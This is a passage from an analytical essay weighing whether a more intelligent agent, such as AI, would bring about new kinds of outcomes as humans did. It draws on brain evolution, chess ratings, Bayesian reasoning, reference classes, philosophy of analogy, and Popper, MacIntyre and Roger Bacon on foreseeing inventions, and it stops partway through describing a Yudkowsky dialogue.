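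Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with less energy. If more thinking would add almost nothing to reproductive success, the brain should shrink. But hominin brains grew. Yudkowsky infers that improvements in how brains worked raised the marginal fitness return on brain tissue, meaning the extra reproductive success from adding a little more of it. Economists call the equivalent effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on lighting than before.

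This doesn't mean that each extra unit of thinking was worth more than the last. Let *b* be the amount of brain tissue and *a* the work that each unit of tissue does, so that the whole brain does *x* = *ab* units of work. Suppose the benefit of this work is 2√*x* and each unit of tissue costs 1. An extra unit of work is then worth 1/√*x*, and an extra unit of tissue is worth *a*/√(*ab*). The brain grows until this equals its cost:

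*a*/√(*ab*) = 1, so *b* = *a*.

If *a* rises from 1 to 3, the brain also grows from 1 to 3 and does 9 units of work. It triples in size even though the returns on thinking diminish throughout, and an extra unit of work ends up worth only a third of what it was.

If the benefit is ln *x* instead, an extra unit of work is worth 1/*x*, and an extra unit of tissue is worth *a*/(*ab*) = 1/*b*. The best size is *b* = 1 however efficient the tissue becomes. So if greater efficiency made hominin brains grow, the benefit of extra thinking can't have diminished as fast as it does with a logarithm, at least over that range.

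That condition may not hold. Richer food and cooking made energy easier to obtain, which would favor larger brains even if the benefits of thinking hadn't changed. Yudkowsky's inference is plausible, but we can't distinguish the two causes from brain growth alone.

He acknowledges that it gives no scaling law for predicting how much more a brain of a given size would achieve. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how their brains process information, so volume measures only a small part of the change. Reproductive success is also a poor measure of thinking. Von Neumann, whom many colleagues regarded as the cleverest person they had met, had one child. Among people today, brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition or disease may account for some of that.

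Yudkowsky finds some evidence in the timing of human evolution. He puts roughly 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. If improvements had been getting much harder to find, the second interval should have been longer. However, selection for intelligence may have become much stronger, which would hide any increase in difficulty.

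He replies that there is a limit to how much it could hide. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a population, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread, where *N* is the number of individuals. In a population of 500,000, an advantage of 3 percent gives a chance of 6 percent and a time of about 875 generations. For an advantage of 0.03 percent, the chance is only 0.06 percent and the time about 87,500 generations, or more than two million years. Mutations that improved the brain must therefore still have given their carriers a substantial advantage. But Yudkowsky concedes that part of this advantage may have come from attracting mates rather than from solving problems.

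He also argues that if returns had diminished sharply, other species should have nearly caught up with humans. Some did, including Neanderthals, who had brains at least as large as ours and survived until about 40,000 years ago, so one species has been this far ahead only recently.

All this evidence comes from below the present human level, and Yudkowsky accepts that recent evolution has not strongly selected for larger brains. Nothing in the record suggests that hominins were approaching a general ceiling on intelligence, but we can't tell from it how much a mind would gain by being more intelligent than humans are now.

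### The distance to perfect chess

Chess is one of the few areas where we can measure how far the best humans are from the highest possible level. Vinding uses it to criticise a popular picture in which chimpanzees score 60 for intelligence, a "village idiot" 90, Einstein 100 and future AI many hundreds more. He argues that people vary more widely than this picture suggests. Computers could beat a novice in the 1950s but did not officially beat the world champion until 1997, when they had about a million times more computing power.

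Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. A player rated *d* points below an opponent should on average score

1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Vinding puts a beginner at about 300. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 is the highest any human has reached, and Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would be rated around 3600. If so, Carlsen was 718 points from perfection and more than 2,500 from a beginner.

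Current programs have already passed 3600 on other rating lists. In May 2026, CCRL (2026), which rates chess programs by playing them against each other, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792. In February, it had rated Stockfish 18 at 4103 in a variant of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The table uses all these ratings as published.

| Player | Rating | Distance from Carlsen | Carlsen's expected points in 100 games |
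|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 300 | 2,582 below | Almost 100 |
| Expert | 2000–2199 | 683–882 below | 98–99 |
| Vinding's perfect player | 3600 | 718 above | 1.6 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | 3792 | 910 above | 0.5 |
| Stockfish 18 (shuffled start) | 4103 | 1,221 above | 0.1 |

A rating measures a player only against others in the same pool, and Carlsen earned his against people. CCRL also warns that the ratings of newly tested programs can fluctuate a lot, and advises readers to compare its lists with others. So the new ratings don't prove that the estimate of 3600 was too low on the human scale, but there is no longer any reason to treat it as a known ceiling. Perfect play might be well above Stockfish. Vinding's main comparison still holds, because the gap between Carlsen and even the highest of the new ratings is less than half the gap between Carlsen and a beginner.

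Even if Carlsen is close to the ceiling in this sense, he could expect to draw only about three of 100 games against Vinding's perfect player and lose the rest. Elo points measure how reliably one player beats another, so even a small gap can decide every match. Chess also has fixed rules, so a more intelligent player can only make better moves. In science and engineering, people often make progress by finding a phenomenon that nobody had thought to use, so chess is a poor guide to how much room for improvement is left there.

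### Known and unknown ceilings

The two hypotheses may therefore be right about different domains. In some, such as predicting the motion of the planets, people are already at or close to a proven limit. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts (checkers) ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake, so no intelligence could beat a human who makes none. The best gas-fired power stations turn more than 60 percent of the energy in their fuel into electricity, and no design can double that figure because nothing can turn more than 100 percent.

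Chess must have a ceiling, because it has a finite number of positions and each has a best result, but nobody knows how far above today's programs that ceiling lies. Nobody has found an overall ceiling in medicine, materials or mathematics. By one common estimate, about 10⁶⁰ small molecules could in principle act as drugs, while chemists have recorded only a few hundred million substances. The size of this space doesn't show that it contains cures of a new kind, but neither universality nor the history of language is a reason to think that people have found most of what it contains.

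Defenders of the single threshold need to show that people could find the valuable results in these open domains on their own, in the time a civilisation has. Deutsch's argument doesn't show this, because it sets no time limit and assumes that people will make the good guesses. The human case contains only one large step and ends at the human level, so it gives the repeating hypothesis no direct support. Defenders of that hypothesis need an actual result that people could not have reached without a more intelligent agent, or a deadline that only such an agent could meet. If an AI finds a catalyst in a week that chemists would have found in ten years, that is an improvement of degree, unless someone needed the catalyst before the ten years were up.

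## How much a single past case can show

In 1938 a trawler crew off South Africa caught a coelacanth, a fish that zoologists believed had died out with the dinosaurs. One fish was enough to prove them wrong, because nobody could have caught it if the group were extinct. A single case can be strong evidence if the competing hypotheses give it very different probabilities. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation on one hypothesis divided by its probability on another. Bayes's theorem then says how far to change one's mind:

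new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, give an example. Suppose echolocation evolves on either 1 percent or 100 percent of planets like ours, and both possibilities seem equally likely. Bats on Earth use echolocation. The likelihood ratio is 100, so we should now think the 100 percent possibility is 100 times as likely as the 1 percent possibility.

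### The human record as evidence

One living species has produced writing, vaccines and a Moon landing, and by most measures it is also the most intelligent. Under both the repeating and single-threshold hypotheses, a gain in intelligence explains these achievements, and the two differ only about gains beyond the human level. Alternatively, the cause may have been accumulated culture or something else. Intelligence may even have been irrelevant, in which case it is a coincidence that the most intelligent species went to the Moon.

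Suppose someone starts out thinking these four hypotheses are equally likely, and judges that the human record would have a probability of 0.9 under each of the first two, 0.7 under the third and 0.05 under the fourth. The first two figures are below 1 because an intelligent species might die out before achieving much. The last is 0.05 because the fourth hypothesis makes the match a coincidence, as if twenty kinds of animal had been equally likely to reach the Moon. Dividing each figure by their sum, 2.55, gives the new probabilities in the first row of the table. Nobody has measured any of these inputs, so the other rows show the results for different ones.

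| Assumptions | Repeating | Single threshold | Culture or another cause | Intelligence irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 35% | 35% | 27% | 2% |
| Coincidence more likely (0.3) | 32% | 32% | 25% | 11% |
| Culture predicts the record equally well (0.9) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2% |
| Starting probabilities of 10, 50, 30 and 10 percent | 12% | 60% | 28% | 1% |
| Single threshold predicts the record less well (0.6) | 40% | 27% | 31% | 2% |

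The human record is strong evidence against irrelevance unless the coincidence was fairly likely to begin with. It barely helps distinguish the repeating hypothesis from the single threshold. In the first row, the repeating hypothesis rises from 25 to 35 percent only because irrelevance loses 23 points, which are split among the other three hypotheses. In the fourth row, someone who starts out thinking a single threshold is five times as likely as repeated ones still thinks so afterwards.

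The last row assumes that the effects of a single decisive threshold would probably have appeared sooner than they did. This is doubtful, since a reactor can also cross its threshold long before anything large happens. Even if the assumption is right, the odds move only from 1:1 to 3:2. An observation of intelligence above the human level could move them much further. For example, a result with a probability of 0.5 under the repeating hypothesis and 0.05 under the single-threshold hypothesis would change the odds by a factor of ten.

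The calculation also favors every hypothesis except irrelevance, because people devised the others already knowing what humans had done. "Culture or another cause" is especially flexible because it covers many possible explanations, and anyone who wants the record to have a high probability under it can choose the ones that fit.

### Only a successful lineage can ask

People sometimes confuse the precedent argument with another argument from evolution. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec reason that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably produce it too, and before long. Their argument is about how hard it is to make such minds, whereas the precedent argument is about what such minds do.

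Shulman and Bostrom point out a problem with inferring from our existence that intelligence is easy to evolve. Intelligence might arise on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, everyone who asks the question will live on a planet where it did arise. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some histories contain observers. It seems to make the likelihood ratio 1, which would mean that our existence is no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

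Philosophers disagree about this. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. On the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1 percent are after tails, so you should think heads 100 times as likely. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Before you see your room number, tails is then 100 times as likely as heads, because it produces 100 times as many people. Once you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads and tails are equally likely.

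If the hypotheses that intelligence is easy to evolve and that it is hard to evolve start out equally likely, the self-indication assumption makes the easy one 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard one. Shulman and Bostrom note that anyone who accepts the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is easy to evolve, even if all other evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one. Anyone who accepts it should also be certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, provided they gave the idea any nonzero probability to begin with. Many people will see that as a reason to reject the assumption.

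The dispute matters less for the precedent argument. People could have wondered why humans differ from apes without ever landing on the Moon or making a smallpox vaccine, just as they could have in a world without echolocation. The selection effect weakens inferences about how easily minds like ours evolve, but it doesn't change the fact that such minds went on to produce new kinds of outcomes.

The human record may still exaggerate how reliably greater intelligence brings new kinds of outcomes. People who write about AI live in societies with computers. Even if most species as intelligent as humans remained hunter-gatherers until they died out, everyone writing about AI would belong to one of the rare exceptions. In that case, 0.9 is too high a probability for the human record, but by the same amount under both the repeating hypothesis and the single-threshold hypothesis.

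### What the timing shows

The timing of evolution gives some evidence about difficulty despite the selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. Those people spent about equally long on each hard lock, even if one of them would normally take a million years. They also had about as much time left at the end as they spent on each hard lock.

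On Earth, the hour is the period in which the planet can support life, and the hard locks are evolutionary steps that would normally take longer than that whole period. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. If it took 4.5 billion years to produce humans and Earth has another 1.1 billion habitable years left, then among similar planets that succeed, the share that do so this early is

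(4.5/5.6)ⁿ.

The probability is a little over a fifth for seven hard steps and about one in 700 for thirty, so a history with dozens of hard steps is unlikely.

Shulman and Bostrom are confident that the human line has passed no more than one hard step since it split from the chimpanzee line, which they date to 6 million years ago. If there were seven hard steps and the last was recent, the other six could have fallen anywhere in 4.5 billion years, so the chance that one of them also fell in the last 6 million is about 6 × 6/4,500, or 0.8 percent. This estimate fits Bostrom's claim that only minor changes separate ape brains from human ones. It doesn't favour either hypothesis about higher intelligence, because one lucky step could be the only threshold or the latest of several.

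### Neanderthals, elephants and crows

More cases would help if they differed usefully from the human one. Neanderthals are the closest we have to a second case. They had brains as large as ours, used fire and fixed stone points to handles, so they are another intelligent hominin with abilities that apes lack. But they shared an ancestor with *Homo sapiens* more than half a million years ago, and that ancestor may already have had some of these abilities, so the two cases are not independent.

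The blog post *Proof from Intelligence (7)* presents Neanderthals as a counterexample in which "the smartest one didn't win". This assumes that the species with the largest brain was the most intelligent. Neither Neanderthals nor *Homo sapiens* had built cities when Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, so the Neanderthal archaeological record would look much the same whether they lacked some ability that we have or died out too early to build them.

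Elephants, dolphins and crows evolved their intelligence more independently of humans. According to Shulman and Bostrom, humans last shared an ancestor with elephants about 100 million years ago and with crows about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Octopuses also use tools, although their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Observers would find intelligence in their own lineage however hard it was to evolve, but they would not have to find it in others, so these cases are evidence that considerable intelligence is fairly easy to evolve from a simple nervous system.

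In slides on the subject, Shulman says that human-level intelligence may also be fairly easy to evolve, or that the step to it from the level of a crow or chimpanzee may be hard. The wormlike ancestor may also have happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, in which case all its intelligent descendants benefited from the same luck.

Arold (2020), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, asks why only humans have developed a technological society when flight, for instance, has evolved several times. He argues that the necessary changes to the brain were not especially difficult, but that natural selection usually fails to keep such intelligence because it has emotional and social disadvantages as well as physical ones. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the first technological species may occupy the niche and prevent others from evolving into it. That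 could explain why humans have no rivals now, but not why no technological species appeared in the many millions of years before them.

These animals also provide some evidence about thresholds. They are more intelligent than their ancestors were, yet the gain brought nothing comparable to writing or vaccines. The single-threshold hypothesis predicts this, because it places both these animals and their ancestors below the threshold. If every large gain in intelligence brought new kinds of outcomes, we might expect crows to do more than bend wires. If the probability of this observation were, say, 0.8 under the single-threshold hypothesis and 0.4 under the alternative, it would double the odds in favour of a single threshold.

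Defenders of the repeating hypothesis can answer that the gains were too small. That is reasonable, but they then need to say how large a gain has to be to count, or they could explain away any failure. They can also argue that dolphins were limited by their lack of hands. That explanation works less well for elephants, which have trunks, and crows, which make tools with their beaks.

### Transitions without intelligence

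In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major transitions in evolution. They include the origin of chromosomes, the genetic code, complex cells, sex, multicellular organisms and insect colonies, and end with human societies with language. Several of these steps made new kinds of living things possible, such as eagles, which can do things that no number of separate bacteria could.

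The list shows that life has crossed more than one threshold, which weakens any general suspicion that such steps happen only once. But greater intelligence didn't cause the earlier transitions. In most of them, units that had reproduced separately began to reproduce together, or organisms gained a new way to pass on information. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* explains the human transition in the same way, arguing that humans became unique among primates when their groups suppressed competition between members and began to act somewhat like a single organism. If so, the human case belongs with insect colonies, and a more intelligent individual would not necessarily bring about another such transition.

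Biologists have not settled which events belong on the list. *Social evolution and the what, when, why and how* notes that others have amended, narrowed and expanded it. Szathmáry himself removed sex from it when he revised the theory in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (2015).

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson compares the rise of humans with events in economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fits two million years of estimated world output with three periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. He finds that output grew about a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before. He writes that this "weakly suggests" a still faster mode within a century. In later work he added an earlier period, the growth of animal brains. The table uses his figures as Yudkowsky quotes them in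 *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*.

| Growth mode | Began | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | Brain size | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | Population | 230,000 years | 148 times |
| Farming | 4700 BC | Population | 860 years | 267 times |
| Industry | About AD 1730 | Economic output | 15 years by now | 57 times |

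Dividing 15 years by each of these speed-ups gives a next doubling time of three weeks to about three months. Hanson's own estimates are somewhat shorter, from a week to a month. *A note on historical economic growth* quotes the two conditions he attached in 2000, that the model of separate modes is right and that a new transition would resemble the old ones.

There may not be separate modes to count. An essay from Open Philanthropy describes the same history as one accelerating curve, with the economy on average doubling faster as it grew. *Phase transitions and AGI* prefers a single-curve model by the economist Michael Kremer, partly because he could test it by checking whether technology grew faster in isolated societies with larger populations. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had modelled the data himself, thought the data were so bad that fancy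 mathematics might offer no more insight than verbal debate.

Even if Hanson's growth modes are real, they add little to the precedent argument. Human brains hardly changed when people took up farming or built factories, so only the transition to hunting could be a case of greater intelligence. The modes are also defined by how fast a quantity grows, and a population could double every week without producing anything of a new kind.

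### Choosing the cases chooses the answer

Each of these comparisons places the rise of humans in a *reference class*, a set of cases that a forecaster treats as similar. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of a success from the number of past successes and failures, shows how much the choice of class matters. If a case counts as a success when it brought something radically new, the rule gives these results for the next large gain in intelligence.

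| Reference class | Successes | Failures | Chance of success next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rise of humans alone | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Humans, elephants, dolphins and crows | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| The eight major transitions | 8 | 0 | 90% |
| Hunting, farming and industry | 3 | 0 | 80% |
| A hundred predictions of a new world, all false | 0 | 100 | 1% |

The figures of 80 and 90 percent are worthless as forecasts because Hanson, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry looked for events that changed a great deal, so their lists could not contain failures. The figure of 33 percent comes from a class that does contain failures, but anyone could make it as low as they liked by adding more animals, such as squirrels and pigs.

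The last row comes from an actual argument, in which a contributor to the website Less Wrong dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion by classing it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". He said that if he had to play, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the change from evolutionary to human design, and conclude that forecasts of business as usual would look far too conservative. Whatever happened, somebody could say afterwards that it had resembled the class they had chosen.

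Yudkowsky accepts that past cases are sometimes a good guide. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, as they had on earlier occasions. Someone could have predicted this from their records without hearing about their plans. He compares such forecasts to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already supplied many similar ones. The origin of life, the invention of farming and self-improving AI do not obviously come from the same barrel.

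Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this in an online debate that includes Hanson's *Friendliness Factors* (2008). Hanson objected to the choice between surface analogies and causal reasoning. He argued that all reasoning leaves out some details, and that which ones to leave out depends on the purpose. A hammer and a mask with similar colours are alike for someone decorating a wall, but not for someone packing a toolbox. He preferred concepts from the study of economic growth because thousands of researchers had tested them on other cases. Yudkowsky replied that using one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and AI nearly settles the argument in advance, because deciding to group them requires a view about what caused them.

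Yudkowsky's criticism of Hanson's grouping is right, but it applies equally to his own. To place AI beside the origin of life, he has to assume that self-improvement is a change of comparable importance, which his opponents deny. Hanson was also less confident in his series than Yudkowsky's criticism suggests. When asked how surprised he would be if the series didn't continue, Hanson put the probability that it wouldn't at between a quarter and a half.

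Forecasters have to choose a reference class, but they can say which cause they think its members share and then look for cases where that cause was present without the effect. Elephants and crows are useful as such cases, even though they fit the precedent argument less well than the major transitions do.

### What makes an analogy good

Philosophers have studied arguments from a single past case since Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes his example of whether Athens should fight Thebes. Thebes had fought its neighbours the Phocians, and the war had turned out badly for Thebes. Aristotle infers that wars against neighbours are bad, and then that Athens should not start a war with Thebes, its neighbour. The precedent argument likewise goes from the human case to a rule that greater intelligence brings new kinds of outcomes,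 and then from that rule to AI. If AI is more intelligent in the relevant sense, the second step is safe, so the argument is most likely to go wrong in drawing a rule from one case.

Counting similarities doesn't make that step safer. The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that the features two cases share must be causally connected, in the known case, to the feature we want to predict. She added that the cases must not differ in any way known to be essential to that connection. Physicists once compared heat conduction to the flow of a fluid. In Hesse's view, the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids.

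Both conditions are a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that metal points would attract lightning, because lightning shared twelve other properties with laboratory electricity. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. What counts as essential also depends on the conclusion. Paul Bartha's 2010 version therefore requires a clear connection in the known case, though not necessarily a causal one. It also requires some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and no critical difference between the two cases. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* objects that words such as "critical" remain vague. But no precise formula has worked better, and Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that analogies have no universal logic.

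The precedent argument meets the causal condition fairly well. Human culture helped the apes Gua and Kanzi much less than it helps children, which links the outcomes to a difference in minds. But psychologists disagree about whether that difference is a new ability to reason about relations or more of a general capacity. The pharmacologist Schaumann was in a similar position in 1934. While testing compounds with structures like morphine's, he noticed that one of them, meperidine, made mice curve their tails into an S, an effect previously known only from morphine. He reasonably guessed that meperidine would also relieve pain, but he needed tests on animals and eventually people to learn that he was right.

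The argument meets the condition about differences less clearly. Humans already have language and a culture that keeps growing, which the apes before them did not. Supporters of a single threshold think this difference prevents another such step, though nobody has shown that they are right. AI systems also differ from evolved brains in how they come about, and any of those differences could prove critical.

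An argument can easily meet this condition when people know little about the new case. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they too had living creatures. Nobody then knew enough about the surface of Mars or Venus to name a difference that would rule out life there.

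## Whether anyone could have foreseen modern civilisation

Reid's guess about the planets was reasonable but wrong. Before modern civilisation, anyone who wondered about the distant future had to guess in much the same way. How well they could have done depends on who was guessing and what they were predicting. They might have predicted a particular invention, such as the air conditioner, or a kind of achievement, such as flight, without saying how anyone would manage it. Or they might have predicted only that something large would happen.

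| Forecaster | A particular invention | A kind of achievement | Something large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ape ancestor, 6 million years ago | No | No | No |
| Hunter-gatherer, 20,000 years ago | Only small improvements to familiar tools | A few, such as flight, as wishes | Could imagine it, with almost no evidence |
| Tenth-century scholar | Only where the principle was already known | Yes, many | Could argue for it, but not say when or how |
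| Outside observer with modern science, 20,000 years ago | Yes, as a possibility | Yes, as a possibility | Could take it seriously, but not be confident |

The ancestral ape fails every time because it had no way of asking whether modern civilisation would arise. Living chimpanzees can prepare for two possible outcomes a few seconds ahead, but there is no evidence that any ape thinks about what its distant descendants might do.

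A hunter-gatherer with a brain like ours could watch a bird and wish to fly. But her experience gave her no reason to expect that anyone ever would, since she probably used much the same tools all her life as her grandmother had. She could also want something without knowing what form it would take. She might have longed to protect her children from disease without imagining vaccination, which depends on the idea that a harmless exposure can prepare the body for a dangerous one.

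The scholar could read about vanished empires, so he knew that societies change. He might even have been sure that something enormous was coming, because many Christians expected the Last Judgement. A forecast as vague as "something large will happen" is therefore easy to make, and he could have been right about it while knowing nothing about industry.

### The air conditioner

Particular inventions are hard to foresee partly because people may not recognise one even when they see its design. Yudkowsky uses the term "strong uncontainability" for cases where an agent's best plans rely on causes and effects that an observer can't yet model, so the observer would have to learn new facts before expecting the plans to work.

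He uses the air conditioner as an example again, this time imagining a tenth-century person guessing how people in the twentieth century might cool a house. This person understands the problem and might suggest living somewhere cooler or running a stream through the living room. An air conditioner instead compresses a gas, which heats it, and releases that heat outdoors. The fluid then expands and becomes cold enough to absorb heat from the room. Even if this person thought of the exact blueprint, they would see only a pointless arrangement of pipes, because they would not know the physics that makes it work.

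However, they could learn that physics, and even without it, a demonstration on a hot day would convince them. Strong uncontainability is a failure to recognise a plan in advance, and it can end as soon as somebody explains the plan.

A weaker kind of unpredictability comes from skill alone. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a page on a website about AI safety, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. But Deep Blue's opponents knew all the rules it used. Uncontainability also depends on the domain. Nobody who knows the basic strategy for noughts and crosses can be surprised into losing, however clever the other player is.

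Yudkowsky gives two arguments for expecting strong uncontainability from a more intelligent agent. The first is that some domains, such as human psychology, are complicated and only partly understood, and discoveries about how to manipulate people have often been surprising. The second is an induction from history. People in the tenth century could not have recognised the twentieth century's best plans, although they too were *Homo sapiens*, so he sees no reason to think we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

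He also gives two arguments against. The first is that some domains are well understood. Chemists know the rules of their subject so precisely that we can be confident no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. The second starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations in a galaxy with billions of planets. If undiscovered physics allowed travel faster than light, it would be even harder to explain why no aliens have arrived. Their absence is weak evidence that even the most capable agents face limits.

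The induction from history is weaker than it first appears, because newer physics has often refined older physics instead of discarding it. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but Newton's equations were accurate enough to get astronauts to the Moon. People in the tenth century had no comparable theory to refine. But knowing the laws of physics doesn't mean recognising every way of using them. Physicists had the laws they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it. A plan could baffle today's physicists without breaking any law they know. They could in principle check it by calculation, which nobody in the tenth century could have done for the air conditioner, but for a complicated enough plan the calculation might take too long to be useful.

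### Popper, MacIntyre and the wheel

Some philosophers have argued that nobody can foresee new knowledge, however much they already know. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper attacked Marxism and other theories based on supposed scientific laws of history. His argument, set out in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, is that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. He concluded that a scientific theory of historical development is impossible, and that "historicism", his name for the search for one, has a mistaken aim.

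The difficult premise is that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper defended it by saying that if knowledge really does grow, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery in full would already have made it. He admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had a separate proof, which he published in 1982, that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods. For example, a computer can produce tomorrow's result today only by computing it today.

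Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's premise is true by definition because he uses "future knowledge" to mean things nobody knows yet. In the same way, it is true by definition that students don't know the answers they don't know, but that doesn't show that an exam will contain any questions they can't answer. The objection is fair but limited, because Popper's defence of the premise was conditional. He could rely on historical evidence to show that knowledge grows in ways nobody anticipated, and the article agrees that this has happened.

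The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre makes a similar argument about concepts in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagines someone in the Old Stone Age predicting that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a companion asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes the rim, spokes and hub, then realises that this description was the invention, so nobody is going to invent the wheel later. The Acton Institute's *Tempering predictions of progress* quotes MacIntyre's general claim that nobody can predict an invention that consists essentially in working out a radically new concept, because the prediction would have to contain the concept.

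But describing a wheel is easier than making one. Slashdot's *Why Did It Take So Long To Invent the Wheel?*, which relays a report by LiveScience, dates the wheel and axle to about 3500 BC, when people were already casting metal alloys and building canals. The hard part was joining a rolling cylinder to a platform that stays still. The ends of the axle had to be almost perfectly round and smooth, and fit closely in the wheels' holes without sticking. So after describing a wheel, MacIntyre's forecaster could have predicted without contradiction that people would one day be able to make one.

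The two arguments show only that nobody can state a new idea in full before anyone has had it, or completely forecast a history that depends on such ideas. Popper said his argument still allows predictions, such as those economists make, of what will happen under given conditions. According to *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, Dallas Baptist University's outline of his book, MacIntyre also accepts that statistical regularities and people's ordinary schedules make some of social life predictable.

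Neither argument rules out predicting that people will fly, because flying is an old concept even though the jet engine is a new one. In the early twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. The Adam Smith Institute's *Future Inventions* accepts Popper's argument but adds that people try to achieve what they want, which influences what they come to know. Long-standing wants are therefore a rough guide to future kinds of achievement. People wanted cool houses and fast ships for centuries before anyone knew how to provide them.

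### Roger Bacon's machines

A letter attributed to Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century English scholar, seems to be an impressive example of such a forecast. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science dates it to the 1270s. *In the Cloud*, an English translation of part of the letter, describes ships that one man can guide and that move faster than ships full of oarsmen. It also describes a car that moves at great speed without any living creature pulling it, and a flying device in which a man turns a crank to make artificial wings beat like a bird's.

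Bacon wrote that people had already made these machines, in antiquity or in his own time, so he was not exactly predicting them. He said he was acquainted with all of them except the flying device, which he had not seen. He knew nobody who had seen it either, but he knew "a wise man who has thought out the artifice". His claim that the machines had been built is almost certainly false, but he was partly right about what was possible, though steamships came about five centuries later and aeroplanes more than six.

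Bacon also gave no hint of an engine, so the letter contains almost nothing that Popper would call future knowledge. Readers have added the engines themselves. A Victorian magazine article at Dickens Journals Online identified the machines in Bacon's descriptions as the steamship, the locomotive and, for his flying device, the balloon, "with some modifications not yet perfected". A later reader would naturally think of an aeroplane, but the one mechanical detail Bacon gave, the beating wings, fits neither a balloon nor an aeroplane.

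Hindsight also makes it easy to overlook Bacon's failed predictions. He wrote of an instrument that would let one man drag a thousand others towards him against their will. He also hoped for a model of the heavens that would turn by itself in step with the sky, and considered it worth more than a king's treasure. He thought it possible because the tides and other things on Earth already follow the heavens. Nobody has built a model that works this way.

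His best predictions were about lenses. He wrote that people could use them to read tiny letters from an incredible distance and to see very small objects, and telescopes and microscopes appeared more than three centuries later. He had studied Arabic work on optics and understood that light bends as it passes through glass. A medieval scholar who knew the relevant principle, as he did here, could foresee something close to a particular invention.

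His general view was sounder than most of his examples. According to the Max Planck Institute's account, he believed that a fuller understanding of natural laws would lead to wonderful inventions. He could believe this, and give reasons for it, without knowing any of the laws that later scientists discovered.

### An outside observer 20,000 years ago

Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments do not apply to an observer who already has modern science, because that observer already has the knowledge that others have yet to discover. Such an observer could describe a nuclear weapon and would only have to judge whether a certain species was likely to build one. Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue *On Fleshling Safety* (2025) is about that judgement. Trapaucius, an immortal machine, tells his friend Klurl about a planet where he once released a simple self-replicating chemical. When he stopped there 20,000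 years ago, he found soft creatures banging rocks together to make handaxes, and using the handaxes to make bows and arrows. Klurl wants to go there at once, in case the creatures have nuclear weapons by now.

Trapaucius thinks this is absurd. His recordings show that the creatures took a million years to get from fire to bows and arrows, and at that rate 20,000 years would be enough for only 2 percent of another such step. He thinks it sensible to extend the line they already have rather than to imagine a sudden bend in it. He also offers what he calls impossibility theorems, which the table sets beside Klurl's answers. (A centrifuge is a spinning machine that can separate the type of uranium used in bombs.)

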